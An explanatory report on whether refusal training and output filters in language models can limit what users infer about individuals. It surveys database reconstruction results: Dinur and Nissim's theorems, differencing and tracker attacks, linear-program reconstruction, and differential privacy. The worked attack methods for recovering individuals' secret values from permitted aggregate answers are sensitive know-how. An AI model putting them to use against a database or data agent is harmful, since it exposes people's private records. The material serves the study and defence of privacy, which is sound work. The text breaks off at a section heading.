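# Database reconstruction and refusal-based privacy in language models: whether filtering answers can bound what a model reveals about individuals

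## What is refusal-based privacy, and where does a model hold data about people?

Refusal-based privacy aims to protect personal data in an AI system by declining some questions about people and answering the others without adding noise. Many chatbots work roughly this way. They refuse to give a politician's private mobile number but will say how many people voted for that politician. Since the 1970s, statisticians and computer scientists have studied whether such schemes limit what a determined user of a database can work out about individuals. In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that an attacker who gets enough answers about groups can rebuild most of the individual records behind them, provided the answers are sufficiently accurate.

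A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a program that continues text. In training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word in a very large body of text. After each round, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's weights, the large set of numbers that determine its predictions. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned", which a trained model might complete with "right", "around" or "back". The choice among likely words is partly random, so the same question can produce different answers. Further training on conversations turns this text predictor into an assistant.

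### Refusal training and output filters

Refusal training happens in that later stage. It changes the weights, so the tendency to decline certain requests becomes part of the model. According to OpenAI's *Clear privacy choices, with protections built in*, the company trains its models to decline requests for details such as home addresses. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that this applies even to data anyone can find online.

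Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rulebook for model behaviour, whether a model should share a phone number depends on context. In one example, a user in Toronto who asks for the mayor's phone number should get the office line. If the user then asks for the mayor's personal number, the model should decline and offer the public contact details again. In another, a user who uploads an alumni directory and asks for a table of names, class years and phone numbers should get the table, because that user already has the data.

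An output filter is a separate program that checks the model's text before the user sees it. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells one as part of a product called Bedrock Guardrails. It sits between the application and the model, and it checks everything that goes into the model as well as everything that comes out, as AWS explained when it launched the product. The part that deals with personal data combines a machine-learning detector with fixed text patterns that the customer can write, and it either blocks what it finds or masks it. AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* describes the detector as probabilistic, so some misses are to be expected. (PII stands for personally identifiable information.)

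ChatGPT users ran into what was probably a filter of this kind in late 2024. Conversations broke off with an error message whenever the chatbot was about to write the name "David Mayer". OpenAI soon fixed that case, but The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that other names still triggered the error, including those of the law professors Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain. Willison (2024), in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why*, noted that the problem affected only the consumer apps, not OpenAI's programming interface for developers. This suggests that the block sat outside the model's weights. OpenAI confirmed that internal privacy tools had flagged Mayer's name, according to a TechCrunch report that Mind Matters quotes.

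### Three places where the data can sit

Some personal data enters the trained weights. Much of the web is about people, and OpenAI acknowledges that its training data may incidentally include personal information. For example, a phone number that someone once posted on a public forum might later become training text. OpenAI describes the weights as patterns, not stored copies of the text, but it also removes duplicate documents to reduce the risk that a model repeats its training data. Researchers use the word memorisation for specific training text that someone can recover from the weights.

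Other data is in the context window, the text that the model receives at the time of use. This includes the user's question, the conversation so far, uploaded files, notes saved from earlier chats and the application developer's instructions. Suppose a manager gives an AI office assistant a folder of staff appraisals and then lets the whole team ask it questions. The model can read the full text of the appraisals whenever it answers, even though they are not stored in its weights. OpenAI instructs its models to treat private content from messages, files and linked accounts as confidential unless they have permission to share it.

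The third place is a connected database. The model turns a question into a query, the database runs it, and the model puts the result into words. An employee might ask for the average salary in one branch office, and the system would compute it from the payroll table. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026), in *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of privacy in such systems, call a language model that works with data in this way a data agent. They argue that filtering the final answer was a workable check when models only answered questions, but no longer is. In a data agent, sensitive values also pass through the generated query, the retrieved rows, the inputs to other software and the agent's saved notes. Builders do need to secure these internal channels, but that would not be enough, because the system would still have to send out answers.

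The three places differ a lot in how closely an answer depends on one person's record. A count from a database changes by exactly one when someone with the counted property joins or leaves. An answer from the weights may not depend on any particular person's data.

### Stating a fact and letting someone infer it

A privacy safeguard can aim to stop a system from ever stating a protected fact, such as a named patient's diagnosis. Refusal training and output filters mostly do this, and anyone can check it one answer at a time. A more ambitious aim is to limit what a person can infer from everything the system states, combined with what they already know.

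A system can succeed at the first and fail at the second. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) describes an example called a differencing attack. An attacker knows that a certain Mr. X is in a medical database and asks how many people in it have the sickle cell trait. The attacker then asks how many people not named X have it. If the answers are 412 and 411, Mr. X has the trait. Both questions cover nearly everyone in the database, so a rule that permits only questions about large groups doesn't block them. A filter could check for the name, but the attacker can instead exclude Mr. X by postcode, date of birth and sex, a combination that often fits only one person.

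Only the difference between the two answers reveals the diagnosis, so the second aim concerns the whole set of answers, including those given months apart or to different users who share them. The individual facts need not look sensitive. Dwork and Roth describe a Mr. T who buys bread regularly for years and then almost stops, from which an analyst might conclude that he has type 2 diabetes. Nobody asked about his health, and the guess may harm him even if it is wrong.

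OpenAI's rules partly address the second aim for confidential material in the context window. They forbid the model to disclose such material in paraphrased or structural forms "that could enable reconstruction". But this is an instruction about the model's behavior, and it doesn't provide a way to calculate how much a user could infer after a hundred permitted answers.

### Why no useful system can prevent all inference

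In 1977 the Swedish statistician Tore Dalenius set out the strictest possible version of the second aim, under which access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn something about an individual that they could not have learned without that access. No useful system can meet this standard.

Dwork (2011) illustrates the problem with a parable. A study finds that smoking causes cancer. Mary smokes, her insurer learns of the finding, and her premiums rise. The insurer has learned something about Mary's health risks from the data, but not from her own record, since her premiums rise whether or not she took part in the study. The only way to spare her would be to suppress the finding, but the purpose of the study was to produce it, and it also leads Mary to join a programme to stop smoking.

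Dwork and Naor (2010) proved this intuition formally in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*. In their example, a database gives the average heights of women of different nationalities, and an attacker knows that the radio presenter Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That fact reveals little by itself, but combined with the published average it gives her exact height, even if she is not in the database.

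The proof generalises the trick. A useful system must give its users information that they could not have predicted. One can extract a nearly random string of bits, *r*, from that information and use it as a key to encrypt some secret *y* about a person. The attacker has the encrypted secret as background knowledge, and can use the system to recover *r* and therefore *y*. Dwork and Naor show that the attacker's chance of success can be close to certainty with access to the system and tiny without it, because the encrypted secret alone looks like random noise. The argument also applies to a system that gives noisy answers, as long as they stay close enough to the truth to be useful, and to one that refuses many questions, provided that its remaining answers contain enough unpredictable information to hide the secret.

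Dwork and Naor concede that their attacker is "arguably contrived", since real attackers rarely come across such convenient background knowledge. They also say that the result is no reason to give up on limiting disclosure. It rules out promising that nobody will learn anything new about anyone, but a weaker promise is still possible, based on comparing the system's behaviour with and without a person's record in the data.

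### Differential privacy

Differential privacy makes that comparison exact. Let *M* be a procedure that takes a dataset and produces an output with some randomness in it. *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ only in the presence of one person's record, and for every set *S* of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

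The condition applies in both directions, so adding or removing one person cannot raise or lower the probability of any result by more than a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε means stronger privacy and usually less accurate answers.

The strength of the protection depends on ε, so calling a system "differentially private" means very little unless the value of ε is given. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, and at ε = 5 it is about 148. If an attacker initially thinks it equally likely that Mary is or is not in a clinic's dataset, seeing an output with ε = 0.1 can make the attacker at most 52.5% sure that she is in it. With ε = 5 the limit is 99.3%, which is almost no protection.

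Mary's premiums can still rise under this definition. A differentially private study would find that smoking causes cancer with nearly the same probability whether or not she took part, and Dwork and Roth state that such a finding does not violate the guarantee, however much it lets others conclude about her. The guarantee uses ε to bound only what her record adds, because that is all that whoever holds the record can control. One can still fairly object that Mary cares about what her insurer knows, not how it found out.

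The guarantee also requires randomness. If a fixed rule's output depends on the data, there must be two datasets that differ in one record and give different outputs, because any dataset can be changed into any other one record at a time. An attacker who knows that the true dataset is one of those two can tell which it is from the output. A chatbot's random wording does little to help, because a count of 412 is the same count in any phrasing. The randomness has to change the figure itself, by an amount matched to the effect of one record.

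Once an output satisfies the definition, no later processing can weaken the guarantee unless it uses the original data again. A language model could reword a differentially private statistic, or write an essay about it, without further loss of privacy. Dwork and Roth also define a looser version, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, which adds a small allowance δ to the right-hand side of the inequality. δ has to be far smaller than one divided by the number of people in the dataset. Otherwise, a procedure that published a few people's complete records could satisfy the definition.

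The definition can cover a whole set of answers about the same data because their privacy losses add up. Under basic composition, a series of answers with privacy losses ε₁, ε₂, ..., ε_k satisfies the definition with an ε equal to their sum, and any δs add up in the same way. Fifty answers at ε = 0.1 have a combined ε of 5, which raises the ceiling on the attacker's certainty about Mary from 52.5% to 99.3%, even though each answer was well protected. Sharper theorems give a total that grows more slowly over many answers. In either case, an operator can set a maximum total in advance, called the privacy budget, and stop answering once it is used up. Exact counts, like the two that gave away Mr. X, cannot fit within such a budget because they have no finite ε.

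## What did Dinur and Nissim prove?

One way to protect a statistical database is to answer every question but add a small error to each answer, so that a true count of 412 might come out as 409 or 415. In *Revealing information while preserving privacy*, Dinur and Nissim (2003) proved two theorems about how large those errors have to be. In the first, an attacker who gets an answer about every possible group of people can rebuild most of the records, even if each answer is off by several per cent of the number of people in the database. In the second, the attacker can do this with an ordinary computer and far fewer questions, roughly in proportion to the number of people, but only if the errors are well below the square root of that number.

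### The model

The database holds one record for each of *n* people. Each record contains identifying details, such as a postcode, date of birth and occupation, and one secret bit, which might be 1 if the person has diabetes and 0 if not. The attacker knows everyone's identifying details but none of the secret bits. In each counting query, the attacker describes a group and asks how many people in it have a 1. The system's answer may be wrong by up to *E* people in either direction. The theorems put no other condition on the errors, so they cover random noise, rounding and any other method that stays within this limit. After the queries, the attacker guesses every person's bit.

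Blind guessing would get about half of the bits right. Dwork, Smith and colleagues (2017) stress in *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data* that the attack works for every pattern of secret bits, including one produced by coin tosses. It therefore doesn't need general regularities like the one Mary's insurer relied on after the smoking study. Coin tosses have no regularities, so any accuracy above half must come from the individual records.

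In the original model, the attacker lists the people in each group, which few real systems would allow. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) restates the model so that a query can only describe people by their identifying details. The attack still works if no two people have identical details. For example, "people whose house number plus day of birth is even" picks out a fairly arbitrary half of the database. *The Price of Privacy and the Limits of LP Decoding* (Dwork, McSherry and Talwar, 2007) points to a more general method that uses hash functions, which turn a person's details into a random-looking number. The attacker also doesn't need to know who the people are at the time. They can learn that whoever has a certain set of details is diabetic, and find out later who that is.

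The attack also works when each person's secret is a whole number rather than one bit, recovering most people's values to within one. The secret can also be whether a person is in the database at all. The attacker then starts from a public list of people, and each person's secret bit records whether they are in the data. Reconstructing these bits amounts to membership inference for nearly everyone on the list.

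The attacks treat each answer as a constraint on what the records can be. *What is Aggregate?* (2021), a draft textbook chapter, illustrates this with three men in an invented census block. If an attacker knows only that their ages lie between 0 and 122, there are 317,750 possible combinations. Learning the median age, 30, reduces these to 2,883, and adding the mean, 34, reduces them to 31. Those two statistics are exact, but Dinur and Nissim showed that enough inexact answers can narrow the possibilities almost as well.

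### The first theorem: answers about every group

With *n* people there are 2ⁿ possible groups, and in the first attack the attacker asks about all of them. The attacker then searches every possible list of *n* bits for one that fits the answers, meaning that for every group, the count computed from the list is within *E* of the system's answer. The true list always fits, and if others do too, the attacker can pick any of them. Dinur and Nissim proved that the chosen list is wrong about at most 4*E* people.

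The proof in Dwork, Smith and colleagues' survey needs only two of the 2ⁿ groups:

1. Take the group of all people whose true bit is 1, and call its size *t*. The attacker doesn't know who belongs to this group, but has asked about every group and therefore about this one.
2. The true count for this group is *t*. The system's answer is within *E* of *t*, and the chosen list's count is within *E* of the answer. The list's count is therefore at least *t* − 2*E*, which means that the list wrongly gives a 0 to at most 2*E* people.
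3. Now take everyone else. The true count for them is 0, so by the same reasoning the list's count is at most 2*E*. The list wrongly gives a 1 to at most 2*E* people.
4. Every mistake is of one kind or the other, so there are at most 4*E* in total.

Researchers usually write the error as a share of the database, *E* = α*n*, so that the list is wrong about at most 4α*n* people. If there are 10,000 people and every answer is within 500 of the truth, an error of 5%, the attacker gets at least 8,000 bits right, or 80%. With an error of 2.5%, the attacker gets at least 90% right. The guarantee is better than blind guessing until the error reaches 12.5%. Any system that keeps attackers from getting more than 60% of the bits right must therefore get at least one answer wrong by 10% of the database or more, as *What is Aggregate?* points out, and that answer would be useless for most purposes.

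Nobody could carry out this attack on a large database, because for 10,000 people the number of questions has 3,011 digits. The theorem still has a practical consequence, because some methods of releasing data answer all of those questions at once. Dwork, McSherry and Talwar report that research statisticians often ask for a "noisy table", an altered copy of the data from which they can later compute whatever they need. If every count from such a table were accurate to within 5%, the table would determine at least 80% of the secret bits. Extracting those bits might take more computing time than anyone has, but that is much weaker protection than not publishing them.

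### The second theorem: about as many questions as people

The practical attack begins with questions about random groups of people. For each question, the attacker in effect tosses a coin for every person to decide whether to include them. Dinur and Nissim's proof used on the order of *n* log² *n* questions, and later proofs reduced this to a fixed multiple of *n*. The version in *What is Aggregate?* uses 20*n* questions, or 200,000 for 10,000 people.

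Next, the attacker has to find a list that fits the answers without trying all 2ⁿ possible lists. To do this, the attacker lets each person's unknown value be any number from 0 to 1, and requires the values of the people in each question's group to add up to within *E* of the answer. This is a linear program, a problem in which every condition limits a weighted sum of the unknowns, and standard software solves such problems quickly. The attacker then rounds each value to the nearer of 0 and 1. In *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, Cohen and Nissim (2018) solved each linear program in less than four seconds on a personal laptop.

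To see why the errors must stay below √*n*, consider a list that is wrong about *m* people. For any group, its count differs from the true count by the number of members who wrongly have a 0 minus the number who wrongly have a 1. A random group includes each of the *m* people with probability one half, so the difference varies like the result of *m* coin tosses and is typically at least about √*m*/2. If the difference exceeds 2*E*, the list cannot fit the system's answer, so the attacker can discard it. Random questions are therefore good at eliminating lists for which √*m* is several times larger than *E*. The remaining lists are wrong about at most some constant times *E*² people.

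In the chapter's analysis, each question eliminates a given bad list with a probability of at least one in ten. The chance that this list remains after 20*n* questions is therefore below 2⁻²ⁿ. There are at most 2ⁿ bad lists, so the chance that any of them remains is at most 2⁻ⁿ. With the chapter's constants, the attacker is then wrong about at most 256*E*² people. Allowing fractional values requires a slightly finer argument but gives nearly the same result.

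The number of mistakes now grows with the square of the error, so the attack recovers nearly everyone's bit if *E*² is much smaller than *n*, and the guarantee disappears as *E* approaches √*n*. Asking more questions helps little. According to Dwork, Smith and colleagues, an attacker with *m* random questions can tolerate errors up to a constant times √(*n* log(*m*/*n*)). By this formula, going from 200,000 questions to 100 million would less than double the tolerable error for 10,000 people. The limit rises to a fixed percentage of the database, as in the first theorem, only when the number of questions becomes exponential in *n*.

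### The numbers for 10,000 people

With 10,000 people, √*n* is 100 people, or 1% of the database. The second attack stops working when errors reach roughly this size, and the provable guarantee ends at much smaller errors. The chapter's constant of 256 is deliberately loose. Dwork, Smith and colleagues give a sharper bound, in which an attacker using a carefully designed set of 2*n* counting queries is wrong about at most 16*E*² people. The table applies this bound and the first theorem's bound to a database of 10,000 people.

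| Largest error in any answer | Wrong bits after 20,000 designed questions | Wrong bits after all 2ⁿ questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 person (0.01%) | at most 16 | at most 4 |
| 5 people (0.05%) | at most 400 | at most 20 |
| 10 people (0.1%) | at most 1,600 | at most 40 |
| 18 people (0.18%) | no better than guessing | at most 72 |
| 100 people (1%) | no guarantee | at most 400 |
| 500 people (5%) | no guarantee | at most 2,000 |

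These guarantees hold for the worst possible errors, and attackers usually do better when the errors are random noise. Cohen and Nissim simulated a database of 100 people, for which √*n* is 10, and answered 2,550 random counting queries with normally distributed noise. With a standard deviation of 4 people, the linear program recovered more than 99% of the bits on average. Average recovery fell below 95% only when the standard deviation reached 7. At a standard deviation of 4, the program needed 1,150 queries to recover more than 95% of the bits and 2,050 to recover more than 99%.

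An error of √*n* is also about the size of ordinary sampling error. Suppose that the 10,000 people are a random sample from a much larger population in which half have the property of interest. The count in the sample will be around 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50, so differences of up to 100 from one sample to another are unremarkable. Noise much smaller than this hardly affects conclusions about the population, so an analyst would accept it, but the second attack can overcome noise of that size.

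The required noise grows with the size of the database but shrinks as a share of it. For a million people, √*n* is 1,000, or 0.1% of the database. Noise of that size would hardly matter in a national total, but it would be much larger than the number of diabetics in one village.

### Which sets of questions allow reconstruction

The groups don't have to be random. What matters is that two lists that disagree about many people always give clearly different answers to at least one question. Linear algebra offers a convenient test for this. Write the questions as a table *B* with one row per question and one column per person, and put a 1 wherever the person is in the group. If *s* is the column of secret bits and *e* the column of errors, the answers are

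$$a = Bs + e$$

How well the attacker can undo *B* depends on its smallest singular value, σ, which is the smallest factor by which *B* can multiply the length of a column of numbers. If σ is close to zero, some changes to the records barely affect the answers, and a little noise will hide them, whereas if σ is large, every change to the records noticeably affects the answers.

When σ is large, the second theorem has a short proof. The *m* errors are each at most *E*, so the length of *e* is at most *E*√*m*. Undoing *B* multiplies this length by at most 1/σ. The attacker's estimates therefore differ from the true bits by a column of numbers whose squares add up to at most *E*²*m*/σ². Rounding gives a wrong bit only if the estimate is off by at least one half, which contributes at least one quarter to that sum. Hence

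$$\text{wrong bits} \le \frac{4E^2 m}{\sigma^2}$$

For random groups, σ² is roughly proportional to *m*. The two cancel, which leaves a constant times *E*² as before.

If the attacker asks about one person at a time, *m* = *n* and σ = 1, so the bound becomes 4*E*²*n*, which is useless once an answer can be off by one. An answer of "one diabetic, give or take one" doesn't reveal whether a single person has diabetes. Narrow questions reveal the most when answers are exact, but when answers are noisy, an attacker learns more from broad groups that overlap in many different ways. A minimum group size therefore fails here, as it did with Mr. X.

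When the conditions of Dinur and Nissim's theorems hold, every database compatible with the published statistics agrees with the real one about most people, so an attacker can use any of them. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) cautions that many different databases may be compatible with the same statistics, in which case no attacker can tell which one is real. That is true of many published tables, but the theorems don't require a unique solution.

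### Wrong answers, faster attacks and ordinary tables

The original theorems assume that every answer is within the error limit. Dwork, McSherry and Talwar showed in 2007 that an attack still works when fewer than about 23.9% of the answers are absurd and the rest have errors somewhat below √*n*. Their attacker also asks a number of questions proportional to *n* and solves a linear program, but looks for the values that minimize the sum of all the discrepancies. A few huge discrepancies then have little influence, much as a few extreme incomes hardly move the median.

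Their proof covers questions that give each person a random weight, or that add some people and subtract others. Cohen and Nissim found in simulations that the same linear program works about equally well with plain counts when every answer has ordinary noise.

The 23.9% limit is exact for this method. Above it, somebody who chooses which answers to falsify after seeing the questions can make the linear program return any list they like. An attacker with unlimited computing time can still reconstruct the database if fewer than half of the answers are wildly wrong. At exactly half, reconstruction can become impossible, because a system could answer half of the questions from the true records and the other half from a copy with every 0 and 1 swapped, and nobody could tell which was which. Even then, the attacker could narrow the possibilities to a few. If only a third of the answers are accurate,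 for example, the attacker can list three candidate databases, at least one of which is nearly right. These results also apply to refusals, since an attacker can treat a missing answer as a wrong one.

The attack also became faster. In *New Efficient Attacks on Statistical Disclosure Control Mechanisms*, Dwork and Yekhanin (2008) replaced the random groups with *n* fixed ones, taken from a well-known type of matrix whose singular values all equal √*n*. Instead of solving a linear program, the attacker does a calculation similar to the one software uses to split a sound into frequencies. This takes on the order of *n* log *n* steps, compared with *n*⁵ log⁴ *n* in the worst case for the 2003 attack. Because the groups are fixed, the new attack also never fails through an unlucky choice of questions.

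A second attack in Dwork and Yekhanin's paper reveals a chosen person's bit after a number of questions that doesn't depend on the size of the database. In the original attack, someone who stops early may have learned nothing, because the bits emerge only once there are about as many answers as people. Suppose an organisation publishes a synthetic dataset that answers three quarters of all questions of the type used in the second attack to within one of the truth. By Dwork and Yekhanin's formula, about 330 questions then reveal a given person's bit with a probability of at least 75%, and repeating the attack raises the probability further. However, these questions multiply people's bits by weights of up to several hundred, so a sum with an error of at most one is extremely accurate. Dwork and Yekhanin call this the weakest aspect of their result.

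Perhaps the most important extension shows that a system isn't necessarily safe if it rejects suspicious-looking questions, such as those that use hash functions or random groups, and accepts only normal statistical ones. In *The Price of Privately Releasing Contingency Tables*, Kasiviswanathan, Rudelson and colleagues (2010) studied the tables that government statistical agencies routinely publish, which count people by combinations of attributes (for example, how many people with blue eyes, brown hair and an August birthday have diabetes). They proved that such counts can stand in for random groups, even though the counts overlap in systematic ways. If the underlying attributes are random, the smallest singular value is about as large as it would be for independent random groups.

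Suppose that the records of 10,000 people contain 100 yes-or-no attributes besides the secret one, and that an agency publishes the 4,950 tables that combine the secret with each pair of those attributes. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, each entry then needs noise of around 100 people, which is √*n* again. But real attributes are not random. Age, income and occupation are related, which reduces the number of truly different groups. The theorem therefore shows that ordinary tables can be enough for reconstruction, but not that every set of tables is.

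*The Power of Linear Reconstruction Attacks* (2012) extends the method to releases that don't look like counts, such as the fitted coefficients of a logistic regression, a standard way to predict a yes-or-no outcome from other attributes. The coefficients satisfy equations in which the secret bits appear only in weighted sums. An attacker who knows the coefficients and everyone's other attributes can calculate those sums and treat each one as the answer to a counting query.

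### What the theorems leave open

The theorems don't rule out accurate answers to a small number of questions. For *m* random questions about *n* people, the noise needs to be around the smaller of √*m* and √*n*. If a system answers only 100 questions about 10,000 people, its answers therefore need to be off by only around 10 people instead of 100.

Some kinds of question need little noise, however many are asked. Suppose a hospital publishes the number of diabetics in each age band. Each patient is in exactly one band, so adding or removing a patient changes one count by at most one, and noise of a few people per count is enough for differential privacy. Such tables, called histograms, lack the overlapping groups that reconstruction depends on. Threshold questions, such as how many diabetics are under 30, under 40 or under 50, do overlap, but each group contains the one before it, and errors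 far below √*n* are again enough. A designer can exploit this if they know in advance which statistics people want, but not if users may ask whatever they like.

A system can also defeat reconstruction without protecting people. Suppose it tosses a coin for each of the 10,000 people, deletes those who get tails, and answers every question by counting the remaining people and doubling the result. If a random group contains 2,500 people with a 1, the typical error is about 50 people. Even among 200,000 such questions, the largest error would probably be around 250, or 2.5% of the database. Yet no attack can reconstruct the full database from these answers, because they contain no information about the deleted people. At best, the attacker learns the remaining half exactly and guesses the deleted half, getting 75% of the database right on average.

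This example proves that nobody can improve the second attack by much. With fewer than exponentially many questions, no method can reliably rebuild nearly all of the records from answers that are off by a fixed percentage of the database. It also shows that preventing reconstruction is a very low standard. About 5,000 people in the example have no privacy, and they could not have known beforehand which half they would be in. Dwork, Smith and colleagues say they often hear weak protections defended on the grounds that only a few people will be hurt. They reply that anyone who accepts this should instead publish a small random sample, which has well-understood accuracy and makes it obvious how many people lose their privacy. Even when the noise is greater than √*n*, membership inference can sometimes work where reconstruction fails.

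### How the result led to differential privacy

Dwork and Roth call the general principle the fundamental law of information recovery, which this report calls the fundamental law of information reconstruction. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* states it as "Giving overly accurate answers to too many questions will inevitably destroy privacy." Dinur and Nissim's second theorem roughly quantifies both conditions. For broad, varied questions, "too many" means about as many as there are people, and "overly accurate" means with errors well below √*n*.

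Before Dinur and Nissim's result, many researchers had hoped for a procedure that would clean a database once and leave it safe for any later use. The result meant that any method would have to add more and more noise as it answered more questions, and more varied ones, or else stop answering. Researchers came to see privacy as something a system uses up as it answers, and they needed a way to measure how much privacy each answer uses up.

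Such a measure also had to avoid the weakness of the half-sample, which protects the database as a whole but not everyone in it. Differential privacy, which Nissim, Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, limits the effect of every single record. The half-sample fails this test because anyone in the sample directly affects the answers. Methods that satisfy the looser (ε, δ) version can answer *k* counting queries with noise of around √*k* people each, times a factor that depends on ε and δ. For 10,000 queries about 10,000 people, the noise is around 100 people times this factor, which is about the scale at which the second attack stops working.

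## Can records be reconstructed when the system refuses some questions?

Records can usually be reconstructed even when the system refuses some questions. Dinur and Nissim's attackers get an answer to every question, while refusals leave an attacker with fewer equations to solve. In the notation *a* = *Bs* + *e*, each refusal deletes one row from the table *B*. The attacker can still recover the secret bits if the remaining rows are varied enough, and most refusal rules leave far more rows than the attacker needs. This assumes for now that the system decides whether to refuse from the question alone, since a refusal that depended on the secret bits could itself reveal information about them.

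### Adding and subtracting exact answers

Systems that rely on refusal answer permitted queries exactly, so *e* is zero. The attacker can add and subtract these answers, which combines the corresponding rows of *B* in the same way. If some combination of permitted rows has a 1 in one person's column and a 0 in everyone else's, the same combination of answers equals that person's bit.

Take six people, A to F, and a system that answers questions only about groups of two to four people. An attacker who wants C's bit asks about ABC and then about AB:

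| Group | A | B | C | D | E | F | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| AB | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Difference | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The same method works for everyone. The counts for AB and CDEF add up to the total for all six people. Subtracting C's bit from that total gives the count for the other five. The system answers questions about 50 groups and refuses 13, and the attacker can work out all 13 refused answers from the 50.

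Totals for ordinary-looking groups can reveal individual records. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979), in *Secure Databases*, describe nine donors to political parties whose individual contributions are secret. The database gives only total contributions by industry, by political leaning, by region and by how much favour the administration has shown the donor. That makes twelve totals, each covering three donors. The twelve equations have only one solution, so anyone with the totals can work out all nine contributions, including the first donor's $60,000.

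### Limits on group size, and the tracker

In 1970 Lance Hoffman and William Miller published a simple method for compiling a dossier on one person from a statistical data bank. The attacker keeps adding known characteristics to a counting query until only the target matches, then adds one they want to check and sees whether the count drops to zero. The obvious defence is to refuse any question about fewer than *k* people. The system also has to refuse questions about more than *n* − *k* people, to block pairs of questions like the two that exposed Mr. X.

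*The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) showed that these two limits almost never work. Its example is an invented college with 12 staff, where Dodd is the only female computer science professor. The system refuses questions about fewer than two or more than ten people. An attacker asks for the total salary of all the women, which is $90,000, and then for the total without computer science professors, which is $75,000. The difference, $15,000, is Dodd's salary. The second group of women is called a tracker. The physician Jan Schlörer had already used such trackers, each built around one target.

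Denning and her co-authors' main contribution was a general tracker, a single group *T* that works against everyone in the database. To learn the total *q*(*C*) for a small group *C* that the system refuses to discuss, the attacker pads it with *T* and then with everyone outside *T*:

$$q(C) = q(C \text{ or } T) + q(C \text{ or not } T) - q(T) - q(\text{not } T)$$

The first two groups together include everyone once and the members of *C* twice, so subtracting the total for the whole database leaves the total for *C*. In the college, the attacker can use the men as *T*. The four answers are $119,000, $90,000, $104,000 and $90,000. Adding the first two and subtracting the last two again gives $15,000 for Dodd.

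Any group with between 2*k* and *n* − 2*k* members can serve as a general tracker. If a system with 10,000 records refuses questions about fewer than 2,000 or more than 8,000 people, it rules out most useful statistics, but any group of 4,000 to 6,000 people still works as a tracker, and "men" is often such a group. A variant with two nested groups works for *k* up to a third of the database. Denning and colleagues cite a calculation by Schlörer that more than 99% of the possible groups are often trackers if all values of each attribute are equally common. They conclude that severe limits on group size "may seriously impair the utility of the database without securing it".

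The attacker needs to know enough to single out the target. Someone who knows only that Dodd is a woman in the computer science department can find out that two people fit this description and that one of them earns $15,000, but not which one. This requirement is often easy to meet. Schlörer found that ten characteristics were enough to tell apart 98% of the records in a medical database.

Banning questions that pick out particular entries, such as "the age of the second person on the list", also doesn't help much, because the tracker describes people only by sex, department and position. *Statistical Privacy* (2025) does argue that such a ban is necessary, since an attacker who can slightly change the weight of one entry between two queries can calculate its value exactly.

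Dorothy Denning later proposed computing each answer from a random sample of the group, so that the questioner cannot control exactly who is included. This deals with the tracker, but does so by making the answers inexact.

### Limits on overlap

Subtraction works because ABC and AB have nearly the same members. A system could therefore refuse any question whose group overlaps too much with an earlier group. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton analysed a strict version of this rule, in which every group has exactly *k* people and no two groups share more than *r*.

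To isolate the target's value, the attacker has to cancel out everyone else's, so each other person included in one question must also appear in another. A question that includes the target also includes *k* − 1 other people, and every other question can contain at most *r* of them. The attacker needs at least 1 + (*k* − 1)/*r* questions, or slightly fewer if they already know some people's values. With groups of *k* = 100 people and an overlap of at most *r* = 1, the minimum is 100 questions.

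The attack itself needs about twice as many. With groups of three and an overlap of one, the attacker asks for the totals of ABC, DEF, ADG, BEG and CFG. The last three totals include everyone from A to F once and G three times, so subtracting the first two leaves three times G's value. For larger groups, the attacker arranges people in a grid and asks for the total of each row and column, adding the target to every column. This takes 2*k* − 1 questions for groups of *k*. Groups of 100 require 199 questions and at least 9,901 people. Dobkin and colleagues proved that with fewer than 5,050 people, no combination of such totals reveals anyone's value, because the database is too small for everyone else to cancel out.

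Limits on overlap can therefore protect amounts such as salaries if the database is small or the system stops after fewer than 100 answers. But they make the system nearly useless. If two groups can share at most one person, any two people can appear together in only one answered question. For a database of 10,000 people, the system could give at most 10,100 answers about groups of 100 in total, across all users. After answering a question about patients in one district, it would have to refuse a question about patients over 80 if two of them lived in that district. It would also have to keep a record of every question it had answered.

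Giving medians instead of totals doesn't solve the problem. Dobkin and colleagues show that if there is no limit on how much the groups overlap, an attacker needs at most 152 medians of groups of 99 people to find one person's exact value.

### Refusals combined with noise

Adding noise of a few people to each answer stops simple differencing, but not Dinur and Nissim's practical attack. Refusing some questions as well does little to stop that attack.

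Suppose a system answers with errors well below √*n* and also refuses 90% of questions, chosen at random. The attacker discards the refused questions and still has answers about random groups. If the attack on 10,000 people needs 200,000 answers, the attacker has to ask about two million questions. This may take longer or attract attention, but the attack can tolerate the same amount of error.

Wrong answers are harder for an attacker to deal with than refusals, because the attacker can't see which answers are wrong. Dwork and colleagues treat the problem as one of error correction, like recovering a garbled message that was sent with some redundancy. If two candidate databases would give clearly different answers to 1,000 of the attacker's questions and similar answers to the rest, the system would have to refuse all 1,000 to keep the attacker from telling them apart. It could do the same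 with 500 wrong answers, because each candidate would then fit half of the 1,000 answers. The 23.9% limit on wrong answers therefore doesn't apply to refusals. An attacker who leaves out the refused questions can cope with 90% or 99% of the answers missing.

A real system would not refuse at random, and it can hide particular people completely by refusing every question about a group that includes any of them. But this soon leaves few questions it can answer. A random group includes any given person half of the time, so hiding one person means refusing half of all random questions, and hiding a second means refusing half of the rest. A system that refuses 90% of random questions can hide three people this way. To hide ten, it would have to refuse 99.9%.

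### When refusal does protect someone

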